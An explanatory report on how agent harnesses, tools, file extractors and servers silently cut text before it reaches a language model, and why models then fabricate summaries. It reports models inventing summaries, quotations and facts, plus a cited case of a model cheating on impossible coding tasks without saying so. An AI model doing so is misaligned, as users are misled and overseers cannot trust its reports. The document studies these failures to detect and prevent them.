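# When an AI agent summarises text it never read: context-window overflow and fabricated summaries

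## What it means for a summary to cover text the model never received

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes text in response. An AI agent connects such a model to other software so that it can search a mailbox, open files or send messages for someone. People use agents to summarise a month of email, a folder of contracts or the minutes of a year's meetings, and they tend to assume that the model receives all of that material. Often it receives only part, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and the surrounding software cuts whatever does not fit. The summary may still describe the missing part, as confidently as the rest.

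Fabrication here means stating something as fact when nothing the model received supports it, regardless of intent. The alternative is an honest failure report, which states that the requested content was not available or that the model did not read it.

### Tokens, the context window and the harness

Models process text in units called tokens. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough average of 75 English words per 100 tokens. The count for a given text varies with the model and the language, so a context window that holds a long English report may not hold its Finnish or Japanese translation.

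The context window is all the text, measured in tokens, that a model can use when it writes a reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to working memory, as distinct from the model's much larger training data. Anthropic's recent models have windows of 1 million tokens, and its other models have windows of 200,000.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of this month's email. The model doesn't open the mailbox itself. It relies on the harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and passes the results back. The harness sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model writes a short structured instruction that calls the email reader. The harness runs the email reader and places its output, called the tool result, in the context window, and the model continues from there. The tool result is the model's only source of information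 about those emails. If the harness or the email reader shortened it, the model can't see the rest of the original, though it can call the tool again if something prompts it to.

The emails also have to share the window with a good deal else:

- the standing instructions that the agent's developer wrote (the system prompt)
- the descriptions of the tools
- the conversation so far, including earlier tool results
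- attached documents and images
- the reply, and any hidden reasoning that the model writes before it

A model's context window can include summaries that replace older conversation in a long session, according to OpenClaw's *token use*, part of the documentation for an agent harness. The user sees little of what the window contains. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a session in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with token counts for each step. About 7,850 tokens of instructions, notes and tool listings are loaded before the user types anything. The user's request adds 45 tokens, and the first four files the agent opens add 6,900 more. The user sees only a brief mention of each file.

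### A mailbox that does not fit

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise 400 emails of 600 tokens each.

| Item | Tokens |
|---|---|
| All 400 emails | 240,000 |
| Context window | 200,000 |
| Less instructions and tool descriptions | 15,000 |
| Less room for the reply | 8,000 |
| Left for emails | 177,000 |

At 600 tokens each, 177,000 tokens hold 295 emails. The model never receives the other 105, which contain about 47,000 words. Comparing the mailbox with the full window, without the deductions, would have put the shortfall at 40,000 tokens, or 67 emails, which is more than a third too low. A window of 1 million tokens would hold the whole month's emails, but after the same deductions it fills up at 1,628 emails, and a busy mailbox reaches that number too.

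Truncation cuts text to a fixed length and discards or sets aside the rest. Which 105 emails it removes depends on the product. The most important factor for the summary is whether the model's input shows that text is missing. A cut is signalled if the input includes an error or notice about it, and silent if it doesn't. After a silent cut, the model receives a request to summarise 400 emails followed by 295 emails, with no indication that the two numbers should match.

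### The New Mexico demonstration

*The context window* (University of New Mexico, 2026) describes a small experiment from April 2026 that shows a silent cut in a text anyone can check, Oscar Wilde's *The Ballad of Reading Gaol*. The explainer is part of *Building intuition about large language models*, a series that the statistician Fletcher Christensen (2026) first made for fifteen colleagues on an AI literacy programme. The poem is about 5,215 tokens long and has six parts of unequal length. Qwen3 14B, running on a home computer through Ollama, a program for running models locally, had to summarise each part in one sentence.

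| Context window | Share of the poem, as the university gives it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 39% | Six plausible summaries, mostly invented |
| 4,096 tokens | 79% | Real content, attached to the wrong parts |
| 8,192 tokens | All | Six accurate summaries |

With the smallest window, the model summarised Part I as an account of the harsh conditions of prison life, a description that would suit almost any prison poem. Part I is about a man facing execution for killing the woman he loved. With the middle window, the summaries slipped by about one place, so that the events under "Part III" came from Part IV. Even if the poem had filled that whole window, Part I would not have fitted, and at most half of Part II would have, yet the reply still had six entries. In both cases the model received the request for six summaries but only some of the text it was asked to summarise.

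A second task asked how the speaker's relationship to the condemned man develops. With the full poem available, the model found the relevant lines deep in Part III. With a 2,048-token context window, it quoted verse that Wilde never wrote, in which the speaker passes the place of execution with a heavy heart, "And saw the dead man's face, and the living man's head." It did not mark the quotation as doubtful. With a 4,096-token window, it mistook the judge, whom the poem calls the man in red who reads the Law, for the prisoner.

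Ollama keeps the end of an over-long text and drops the earlier part. *How these artifacts were made* (2026), the University of New Mexico's record of the project, reports that the university first thought the software cut the end of the poem. This seemed consistent with the results until Christensen noticed that the small windows gave right answers about the ending and wrong ones about the opening. An older version of Ollama's source code keeps a few opening tokens and the end of the prompt, deletes what lies between, and writes a warning to the server's log. The model could not report the loss because the log is not part of its input.

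#### How much of the poem was in the smallest window

The university describes the 2,048-token condition inconsistently. It says that about 39% of the poem was in the window, but it also attributes the six summaries to "near-zero poem content". The 39% is 2,048 divided by 5,215, which assumes that the poem filled the whole window. If that were true, the model would have had all of Parts IV, V and VI and should have managed half of the task.

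The true share is therefore at most 39%, because the request took up some of the window and the reply needed more. In the same older code, when the window fills up during a reply, Ollama deletes the oldest half of the text in it to make room. A prompt already trimmed to exactly 2,048 tokens would reach that point almost as soon as the reply began, leaving roughly 1,000 tokens, or about Parts V and VI. If the 2026 version works the same way, this would explain another of the university's results, in which the model with the smallest window drew almost entirely on Part V when asked what the poem argues about prisons. The deletion would not bring the share down to near zero, but the true figure is unknown without a log of the tokens that remained.

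#### What the result can support

Christensen tested one small model on one poem and printed a single reply for each condition. He switched off the model's reasoning mode because hidden reasoning used an unpredictable number of tokens, which made the window sizes harder to compare. A model that reasons first might notice that the opening is missing, but its reasoning would also leave less room for the poem.

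Wilde's poem is also famous and was probably in the model's training data. The university dropped one task, on the poem's biographical background, because the model's prior knowledge of Wilde made up for text it had not received. A model summarising someone's private email would not have such prior knowledge to fill in for missing text.

The small context windows were settings, and the model itself could have taken far more. *Qwen3 14B Instruct*, which describes a version of the model, gives its native limit as 32,768 tokens. But the settings were plausible, since the middle one, 4k tokens, is the default on a machine with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory, according to Ollama's *Context length*. Ollama advises at least 64,000 tokens for agents, which a user on such a machine will not get without changing the default.

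Two informal reports suggest that the problem is not limited to Qwen3 or to verse. In *Gemma 4 wrote three summaries in one response*, a developer writing as thehwang gave a meeting transcript of about 5,000 tokens to Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, again through Ollama with a 2,048-token window. The reply began with a mostly invented summary, including action items for named people. Next came a note that the transcript did not contain this information, followed by a more cautious second attempt. Three runs gave the same pattern, but they used a setting that removes randomness, so they are not much more informative than one. The disclaimer is better than nothing, but thehwang's checking script missed it because it looked only for a summary block. An agent that passes the first block on to the next step would make the same mistake.

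In the other report, the model invented nothing. In January 2025 the programmer Simon Willison piped about 63,000 tokens of source code to a model, which returned a description of what seemed to be only the last file. Willison caught the problem because he knew what the code contained and checked the token count, which showed that the model had received only 2,048 tokens, Ollama's default limit at the time. A summary that covers only part of the text can therefore contain no false sentences, and the error is in treating it as a summary of the whole.

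### Unread, overlooked and condensed text

A larger window cured the summaries in the New Mexico demonstration. It did not cure everything. The university also asked about the night before the execution, a scene in the middle of Part III with a chaplain in white and a governor with a yellow face. All four window sizes that it tried gave a wrong answer:

- At 2,048 tokens the model answered with burial imagery from Part VI.
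- At 4,096 it gave a morning scene from Part IV.
- At 8,192, with the whole poem present, it gave a passage from Part I.
- At 16,384, with about 11,000 tokens to spare, it repeated the 8,192 answer word for word.

The first failure is a case of unread text, because almost all of Part III had been removed before the model began. The last two are cases of overlooked text, because the right passage was in the window but the model used another. The failure at 4,096 tokens could be either. Simple division suggests that all of Part III would have fitted, but if Ollama deleted half of the window to make room for the reply, almost none of it remained. The wrong answer would look the same in both cases, so the answer alone can't show whether to enlarge the window or change the model.

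Overlooked text has its own research literature. In *Too Long, Didn't Model*, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025) tested seven leading models of the time on whole novels, asking about plot, setting and elapsed time, and found that none kept a stable understanding at length. Newer models do better on simple retrieval, though Anthropic still warns that accuracy and recall fall as the window fills. Someone running an agent can detect unread text with code that counts what went into the window, but has to check the answers against the source to find overlooked text. The rest of this report covers unread text, and a third kind of loss where it leads to the same guessing.

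That third kind comes from compaction, in which the harness replaces earlier parts of a long session with a shorter summary so that the session can continue. In its Claude Code simulation, Anthropic sets the summary at 12% of the length of the conversation it replaces and notes that full tool outputs "are gone" afterwards. This seems to have happened in the New Mexico project. Christensen built the explainers in long sessions with Claude, Anthropic's model, and a planning decision about how to order the material on bias was missing from the first draft. According to the University of New Mexico, compression of the session had probably begun by then. Christensen restored the decision when reviewing the draft.

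In the mailbox example, compaction makes room for the remaining 105 emails by condensing the 295 the agent has read, but it can lose details from those 295. At the simulation's rate, their 177,000 tokens shrink to about 21,000, which is 72 tokens or some 54 words per email. If those 54 words omit the delivery date a supplier proposed in an early email, the model can no more answer a question about that date than if it had never received the email. A log of tool results would still list the email as delivered. To know what a summary can be based on, an operator needs to know what was in the window when the model wrote it, as well as what had entered earlier.

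## Finding where text is cut before it reaches the model

One of the 400 emails in the mailbox example came from a supplier early in the month. It proposes a delivery date and has a quotation attached as a Word file, whose footer limits the price to 30 days. Before a model can summarise the email, a tool has to find it, other code has to turn the attachment into plain text, the harness has to pass the result on, and the model's server has to accept the whole request. Each step has its own limits, often set by a different company. It matters which step lost the text, because a larger context window won't restore a footer that a file reader dropped.

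Software that cuts text can report the cut to the model (in a notice in its input), the developer (in an error or log entry) or the user (in an on-screen message). Often it reports the cut to only one of them, and sometimes to none.

### Turning the attachment into text

A Word file is made up of separate parts, and a model usually receives only the text that a program called an extractor takes from them. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, placed unique marker strings throughout Office files, ran ten widely used extractors on them and searched the output for the markers. Two of the extractors for Word dropped six kinds of visible text, including headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. Li also found footers containing text in 56% of 1,000 Word files from government collections.

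Li also gave eight chat assistants and coding agents a manual whose footer set a maximum safe pressure. In 46 of 80 trials, the system ignored the limit and gave no warning. Four systems failed every time, three never failed, and one failed in six of ten trials. Such a sharp split suggests the outcome depended mostly on how each system read the file. This failure looks like overflow to a user, but it can happen with a one-page document and an almost empty context window.

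File readers can have length limits too. In *Silent Truncation*, the blogger Bryan (2026) describes giving Mistral's assistant a technical document of about 243,000 characters. Whether Bryan uploaded the file or gave its web address, the assistant received only about the first 45,000 characters (19%) and reviewed them as if they were the whole document. Bryan noticed the problem only when a review of another document ignored its entire second half.

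When Bryan pasted the same text into the chat, all of it went through. The model could evidently take the whole document, so the cut happened in the file reader. This is one person's account of one product, and the exact limit of 46,666 characters comes from the model's answer to a question, though a model has no dependable knowledge of the software that prepares its input. Bryan also found that several models' file handlers silently rejected some file types until the file name ended in .txt.

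### Limits on what a tool returns

The agent may never retrieve the supplier's email. Search services commonly return results one page at a time, or stop at a maximum number, and an agent can treat the first page as the complete list.

In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such problems in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific databases and programs packaged for AI agents. They called a failure silent if the tool call appeared to succeed, the result was incomplete or otherwise unfit for the task, and nothing adequately disclosed this to the agent or user. A language model read the documentation and proposed likely faults. An agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite then tried queries aimed at those faults, and two of the researchers checked the outcomes for 15 databases by hand.

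They confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. Of these, 52 arose in a database's own interface for programs, and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects that interface to the agent. Some examples are close to the mailbox problem:

- EMDB, an archive of electron-microscopy data, has more than 61,000 entries, but a search returned at most 1,000 rows. A broad search could therefore return less than 2% of the archive.
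- In CTIS, the European Union's register of clinical trials, the agent misjudged whether its results were complete because they came in pages.
- For ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, the tool reported success and returned an empty list of outcomes. The website states plainly that no results have been posted.

The EMDB case also shows that the source of a cap can be hard to identify. Singh and colleagues attribute it to the database's interface in one passage and to the wrapper in another, and the two would look the same to the agent.

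The researchers tested places where the documentation already suggested a fault, so the 91 cases don't give a failure rate for tools in general. Many involve a missing field or a search filter that works differently from the one on the website, rather than truncation. The most relevant finding, an informal one, is that the agent generally reported open failures, such as a refused login, but often did not report silent ones. The researchers deliberately did not ask it to check for completeness, and ordinary users rarely do either. An email search that returned only its 100 newest matches would also leave out the supplier's email without any warning.

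Even if the email tool returns everything, the harness may shorten the result before adding it to the context window. *Silent Tool Truncation*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, says that OpenAI's coding agent Codex limits a tool result to 10 KiB or 256 lines, whichever comes first. Codex keeps the beginning and the end and replaces the middle with a marker. The post gives Claude Code's default limit as 25,000 tokens. These figures are second-hand and the products change often, so a developer should check them against the version in use.

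If they are right, the tool-result limit cuts text long before the context window fills. If a tool returned all 400 emails at once, about 41 would reach the model under a limit of 25,000 tokens, and about four under a limit of 10 KiB (roughly 2,500 tokens of English). An agent that reads the emails one at a time avoids this limit, but the results accumulate until they fill the window.

The marker in Codex shows that text was cut, but tianpan.co points out that the marker is ordinary text, which a model can ignore. The tool result has no separate field that a program could check for truncation.

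### Retrieval that passes on selected passages

Some agents use retrieval. They divide the mailbox into passages, index them and give the model only those that best match the request, instead of whole emails. This works well for a question such as "When will the supplier deliver?", because the right passage should rank near the top. It works much less well for "Summarise this month's email", because no email matches that request better than the others. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to what the summary should include, and the summary omits any passage below the cut-off.

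Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes one way text is cut when the input is too long. Under the AUTO setting, Cohere's interface splits the documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the least relevant until the rest fits. It never drops the last few messages of the conversation. If those messages and a single document still do not fit, it returns an error.

According to Cohere's reference for version 1 of the interface, AUTO also sorts the documents and the conversation by relevance. In a month of email, that could place a supplier's revised delivery date before the original one. A second setting, AUTO_PRESERVE_ORDER, drops material but leaves the rest in its original order. Cohere offers AUTO only on its own platform and AUTO_PRESERVE_ORDER on Azure, Amazon's services and private installations, so moving an agent to another host can change what happens to long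 input.

Truncation is off by default, so input that is too long produces an error. If the developer adds connectors, which link the model to outside sources of data, truncation is on by default and the input is cut instead.

Retrieval also makes it harder to know what the model received. OpenAI lets developers request file search results along with the model's reply. Without those results, a developer who sees that a summary omits the delivery date can't tell whether the search failed to return the passage or the model overlooked it.

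Text can also be lost while the harness builds the index. To make a passage searchable, an embedding model turns it into a list of numbers, and that model has an input limit too. One component of LangChain, a library for building agents, raises an error by default if a text is too long, but has two other settings that truncate it. Ollama's *api* (2025), a code library for sending requests to Ollama, also has an option to truncate text that is too long. If the index covers only part of a long email, a search for something in the rest may not find that email.

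### The server's input limit

The remaining text goes into a request to the server that runs the model. If the request is longer than the context window, the server can reject or shorten it.

Ollama shortens it. The New Mexico demonstration involved a single long message. In an agent session the input is a series of messages, and an older version of the source code from Ollama selects among them as follows:

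1. It always keeps the latest message.
2. It works backwards from there, adding one earlier message at a time and counting the tokens of the whole selection, including the system messages (the system prompt).
3. When a message would take the total over the limit, it stops. That message and everything older are left out, apart from the system messages.

When an email agent makes a tool call, the latest message is then the tool result, and the user's request comes earlier. If the emails nearly fill the window, this procedure keeps them and drops the request, including any instruction to mention unread emails, even if the request is only 20 tokens long. If the tool result is longer than the whole window, the procedure still passes it on, and the server has to cut inside the message, as it did with Wilde's poem.

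The only trace of the dropped messages is a log entry at debug level. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of a course on Ollama, describes the same behaviour and warns that the server's default log settings do not show that entry. Neither the model nor the user is notified of the cut, and a developer using the default settings won't see it either.

Ollama's 2025 code library had one option to control this truncation and another to set whether the server removes older history or returns an error when it reaches the limit. Ollama's current documentation page on chat requests lists neither, so a developer who wants an error should test the options on the installed version first.

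OpenAI's Responses interface for developers rejects input that is too long with a 400 (bad request) error by default. If a developer chooses "auto" instead, OpenAI drops items from the beginning of the conversation. OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation*, from the documentation for another of its code libraries, gives an earlier version of this rule, in which "auto" dropped items from the middle. The change matters for an email agent because the user's request and the first emails are at the beginning.

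Actual truncation may also differ from what the documentation describes. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that "auto" truncation cut anything above about 75,000 tokens to about 72,000, far below the limits of the models involved. Nobody has confirmed this, but it is easy to test.

Even a clear error may not show its cause, because the input the model receives can be much longer than the request the developer sends. Another forum user, in *Responses API*, kept exceeding the context window with short messages and a system prompt of 7,000 characters. The user suspected the file search or the stored conversation history, both of which OpenAI adds to the input on its side.

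### Why an error from the server may never appear

Text can be cut before it reaches the model even when the interface rejects long requests. An error in the middle of a task leaves the user with nothing, so harness developers have a strong reason to prevent it. They usually count the tokens before sending and remove messages until the rest fits, and the interface then answers normally. In the mailbox example, the harness sends 295 emails to a server that would have refused 400, so no error occurs, and an error-free log shows only that the final request fitted.

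Software for building agents includes this kind of trimming. *Build the Chat Prompt*, a page in the documentation for the chat framework kani, describes a default prompt containing the system prompt, any messages the developer has marked to always be included, and as many of the latest messages as fit. The prompt doesn't indicate where messages were left out. LangChain provides a function that can keep only the last part of a conversation, up to a chosen number of tokens.

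Other harnesses leave the model some sign of what they cut. Prompty, another library for this purpose, drops the oldest messages but inserts a short summary of them after the system messages. The summary shows the model that there were earlier messages, but it is formatted as a message from the user, who never wrote it. Enfer AI's *API Parameters Support* describes a gateway, a service between a harness and the model's server, that removes messages from the middle and also adds a summary message. With such a gateway, a developer's input may be trimmed even if they wrote no trimming code.

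Compaction, covered in a later section, carries the same risk. Occasionally someone notices the failure. tianpan.co mentions users of LangGraph, a framework for agents, whose summarising step dropped tool results from the history. LangGraph expects every tool call to have a matching result, so the session could fail with an error. Without that requirement, the results would have disappeared unnoticed.

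Users seldom learn that text has been cut. *The server cleared a prefix of the conversation*, a thread on a Google developer forum, describes an exception. People there report seeing a notice that the server had removed the start of a conversation because it had grown too large, and one of them was still on the first prompt. An on-screen notice helps the user, but it doesn't alert the model unless it is also included in the model's input.

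### Limits and defaults by product

The table lists the overflow rules above. The Codex and Claude Code rows apply to single tool results, and the others apply to the whole request.

| Product and setting | What it keeps | What it drops | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, older source code | System messages, the latest message and recent ones that fit | Oldest messages | The developer, with debug logging on |
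| OpenAI Responses, "disabled" (default) | Nothing, as the request fails | Nothing | The developer, by a 400 error |
| OpenAI Responses, "auto" | Later items | Items from the beginning | Nobody, by error at least |
| Cohere version 1, OFF (default without connectors) | Nothing, as the request fails | Nothing | The developer, by an error |
| Cohere, AUTO (version 1 default with connectors) | Last few messages and the most relevant passages | Least relevant passages | The developer, only if one document will not fit |
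| Codex, according to tianpan.co | Beginning and end, up to 10 KiB or 256 lines | Middle | The model, by a marker |
| Claude Code, according to tianpan.co | Up to 25,000 tokens | The rest | Unclear |

Developers using an interface that the table leaves out, such as Anthropic's, can test how it handles overlong requests by sending one that is certainly longer than the context window and checking whether it returns an error. The request has to bypass the harness, which might trim it first.

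Published limits go out of date quickly, and even official pages can contradict each other. Ollama's default context length is 4k tokens on machines with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory, 32k from 24 GiB and 256k from 48 GiB. Ollama's FAQ lists 4,096 tokens without mentioning memory, and an old copy of the FAQ that is still online lists 2,048. A developer with 48 GiB of graphics memory who trusted the old copy would be wrong by a factor of more than 100. The command `ollama ps` shows the context length in use for a running model.

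### Locating a cut by comparing lengths

When a summary seems to have missed something, an operator can find the step responsible by measuring the same material at four points. Code should do the measuring, because the agent's own account of what it read may be wrong.

1. **At the source.** Ask the mail server how many emails match, and add up their lengths.
2. **After extraction.** Save the plain text that the extractor produces and measure that.
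3. **In the tool result.** Record what the harness adds to the conversation, after any shortening.
4. **In the final request.** Record the complete request as it leaves the harness, and measure the emails in it.

Take the mailbox again, with an email tool that returns only the 350 newest messages:

| Point | Emails | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the source | 400 | 240,000 |
| After extraction | 400 | 240,000 |
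| In the tool results | 350 | 210,000 |
| In the final request | 295 | 177,000 |

The tool failed to return 50 emails, and the harness removed another 55 to fit the window. Someone who looked only at the final request would see that it was full and switch to a model with a larger window. That would bring back the 55 emails the harness removed, but the supplier's email, one of the oldest, would still be missing because the tool never returned it.

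Counting emails as well as tokens makes the comparison more reliable, because a duplicated email can hide a missing one in the total. A search that returns a round number of results, such as exactly 1,000 rows, has probably reached a cap.

Comparing lengths is less reliable for the step from source to extracted text than for the others. An HTML email contains so much formatting code that its length falls sharply even when no words are lost, while a missing footer barely changes the total. A better check here is Li's method of putting a unique string in each of the body, header, footer and footnotes of a test file, then searching the extracted text for each one.

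The records also have to come from the data itself because, according to tianpan.co, some interfaces shorten a tool result on the developer's screen while the model receives all of it. The blog describes Claude Code responses that appeared as snippets of about 700 characters. It first calls this a display problem but later says the missing text never reached the model, and only a log of the request could show which is correct.

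If the server trims the prompt, the model receives less text than even the final request contains. Ollama returns the number of tokens in the prompt, `prompt_eval_count`, with each reply. An operator can compare this number with the request's token count, measured with the same model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If Ollama returns 4,096 for a request of 60,000 tokens, the server made the cut. The 2025 code library also has a debugging option that returns the assembled prompt without running the model, so an operator can check it for the missing passage.

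An agent sends many requests in one session, and each can contain different parts of the material, so the request to measure is the one that produced the summary. If that request contained the supplier's email in full, and the server's count matches, then the model received the delivery date but did not use it.

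## Why a model guesses instead of reporting the gap

If the harness silently drops the supplier's email, the delivery date is in neither the context window nor the model's training data. The model could still write that some of the month's email seems to be missing, but little in its input or training makes that likely.

### No token marks the gap

If the 400 emails arrived evenly over a 30-day month and the harness silently drops the oldest 105, the first email the model receives dates from about the 8th. The input would look the same if nobody had written in the first week. A clue such as a reply that quotes a missing email could reveal the loss, but only if the model notices that the quoted email is not in its input.

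Models have trouble finding omissions even when they are given the complete text. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and code changes. The average input was only 5,000 tokens, and a simple program could solve every task. The F1 score falls when a model overlooks a missing line or lists one that is still there. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged 71.2%, and GPT-4.1 averaged 49.3%.

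The models found added text far more easily than missing text. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems, three of the models scored nearly 99.5% at finding them. The same three scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% at finding lines missing from poems.

The explanation that Fu and colleagues suggest concerns attention, the mechanism by which these models relate tokens to one another. A missing line has no token for the mechanism to attend to. To test the idea, they put a marker reading "missing line" at each gap:

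| Model | Average score, gaps unmarked | Average score, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

The gains are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, and that would help whatever the cause. For someone building an agent, the size of the gain matters more than the mechanism.

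These scores are from early-2025 models, and current models may do better. But a newer study found much the same weakness in a related task. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. The checker scored a correct note and a copy with one error, and succeeded if it gave the flawed copy the lower score. Across eight designs, the checkers succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Random guessing would give 50%. Asking the model to list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note helped, though the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

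In both studies the model had the full original. After a silent cut, an agent has only the shortened copy, so its task is harder. The list-and-check method can't help because the list won't include the missing facts.

### The request calls for a complete answer

The prompt "Summarise each of this month's emails in one line" presupposes that the model has the emails. It also sets a format, one line per email, that has no place to report that the model didn't receive one.

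A model often has enough information to write a plausible summary of text it hasn't read. Agents commonly list a mailbox before opening anything, so the sender and subject of the supplier's email may reach the model even if its body doesn't. From the subject "Delivery schedule and quotation", a model can write "Supplier confirms the delivery schedule and attaches a quotation." The email does include a quotation, but the supplier had only proposed a date, and a reader of the summary might book a warehouse for that date. Models also fill gaps with general knowledge, as happened with the prison poem in the New Mexico demonstration.

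Asking a model to answer only if it knows may not stop it from guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday as day and month, but only if it knew the date. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates. The prompt specified the date format but not what to write if the model didn't know the date. That omission may matter. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) compared instructions meant to stop agents from inventing values after a failed tool call, and found that the effective ones named a state the model could report instead of answering.

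### How training and grading reward guesses

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, trace the habit of guessing to two stages of a model's development.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It learns recurring patterns such as spelling well, but birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. For a fact with no pattern and no support in the training data, that judgement is close to a coin toss, so the lower bound on generated errors approaches 100%. They also show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, and the contents of a private email normally don't appear in that data at all.

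The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match those of its training text. Later training can break that match by teaching the model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the facts. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages that answer.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including an admission of ignorance. A guess with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* on average, and an admission scores 0, so even a wild guess pays. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a chosen confidence threshold. The average score of a guess becomes

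*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Below that threshold, admitting ignorance scores better.

Suppose an agent hasn't read the supplier's email. Suppose also that it has a 5% chance of being right if it guesses the exact delivery date, and an 80% chance if it writes only that the supplier discusses delivery.

| Reply | No penalty | Penalty 1 (*t* = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (*t* = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (*t* = 0.9) |
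|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact date | 0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 | −8.50 |
| "Supplier discusses delivery" | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| "I did not receive this email" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75. The formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the later version.)

A moderate penalty for wrong answers stops the model from inventing the date but still rewards the vague line, because that line is likely to be true. The user also needs to know whether the model read the email, and the scoring rule doesn't measure that. With this penalty alone, the model would still write harmless-looking summaries of some emails it hadn't read, and a user who relied on one could miss the 30-day limit on the quotation.

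Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank that answer below a fair one that includes made-up information.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version, adds an example and an experiment. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet it scored slightly lower on plain accuracy.

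In one experiment, four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, the usual headline score, so a developer trying to maximise that score would reject the technique. When the prompt stated how errors and abstentions would be scored, the technique outscored the ordinary model at every penalty tested.

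#### Objections to the incentive argument

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that some questions have no available answer, however capable the model, so better models and better search alone will not end guessing. A question about an email that never entered the context window is a clear case. The article also rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain.

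A harder objection is that public benchmark scores are not the signal used to train a model. Kalai and colleagues respond that developers choose data, designs and training methods partly by those scores. That is plausible, but their experiment shows which technique a score would favour, not that scoring caused any particular model to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) suggests a more direct cause: reward models, which score replies during training. If they score long, confident replies above accurate ones, training will encourage a model to invent details.

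In a 50-item test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking eliminated unsupported answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, though both also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The test is small and the models are old, but it suggests that instructions can override a model's default of guessing, at least when the model can tell that evidence is lacking.

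Grading alone does not sufficiently explain that last condition. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) found that agents tended to report failure honestly when a tool refused access outright, and to fabricate when it returned partial data. If agents guessed only because grading had taught them to, they should guess as readily after a refusal. More likely, grading inclines them to guess, and when text is cut without notice they have no reason to do anything else.

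### Asking the model whether it read everything

If a user asks the agent, "Did you read all the emails?", the model answers from the same 295 emails and its own summary, which may have an entry for each of the 400. Nothing in that material contradicts a "yes". The model would also answer "yes" if it had received the whole mailbox, so the answer is only weak evidence that it did. In a long session, the harness may have trimmed or compacted the emails by then, leaving the model with even less information than when it wrote the summary.

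A "no" is only slightly better evidence. The question implies that something is wrong, and the model may answer "no" for that reason even if the summary was sound.

It can still be reasonable to ask the model. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' answers to questions about their own confidence helped to predict whether they were right. But confidence in a fact depends on what the model learned, while knowledge of what the harness delivered does not. Asking is more useful when an error message signalled the cut, because the question can direct the model to a message it overlooked. Asking for something checkable, such as the date and subject of the earliest email in the input, also helps, because the answer can be compared with the mailbox.

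### Lying, confabulation or indifference to truth

People who work with these models disagree about what to call an invented summary. Some call it lying, which usually means saying something the speaker believes is false in order to mislead. Others call it confabulation, a medical term for unknowingly filling a gap in memory. Still others say the model is indifferent to truth and produces whatever seems likely to satisfy the request.

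Some people call these fabrications lies because they suit the user suspiciously well. In a comment on the Alignment Forum post *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, a user describes asking ChatGPT for quotations from a large PDF. Nearly all of them were invented, and when the user asked for real ones, ChatGPT invented more. Those who see this as lying argue that if the software had failed to read the file, the model probably had some sign of the failure and withheld it. Another comment on the post cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even though the prompt asked it to say if a task was infeasible. That figure is second-hand, and the tasks differ from text being cut without notice because the model had access to evidence that something was wrong.

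The case for confabulation is strongest where no such evidence exists. A model that receives 295 emails and no notice that others are missing has no information about the other 105 to conceal. Inconsistent behaviour also fits confabulation better than a consistent aim to deceive. When someone else repeated the PDF request, one version of ChatGPT immediately responded that it couldn't read the file. Another gave a very short, genuine quotation from the document, apparently from memory, and responded that it couldn't read the file when asked for more.

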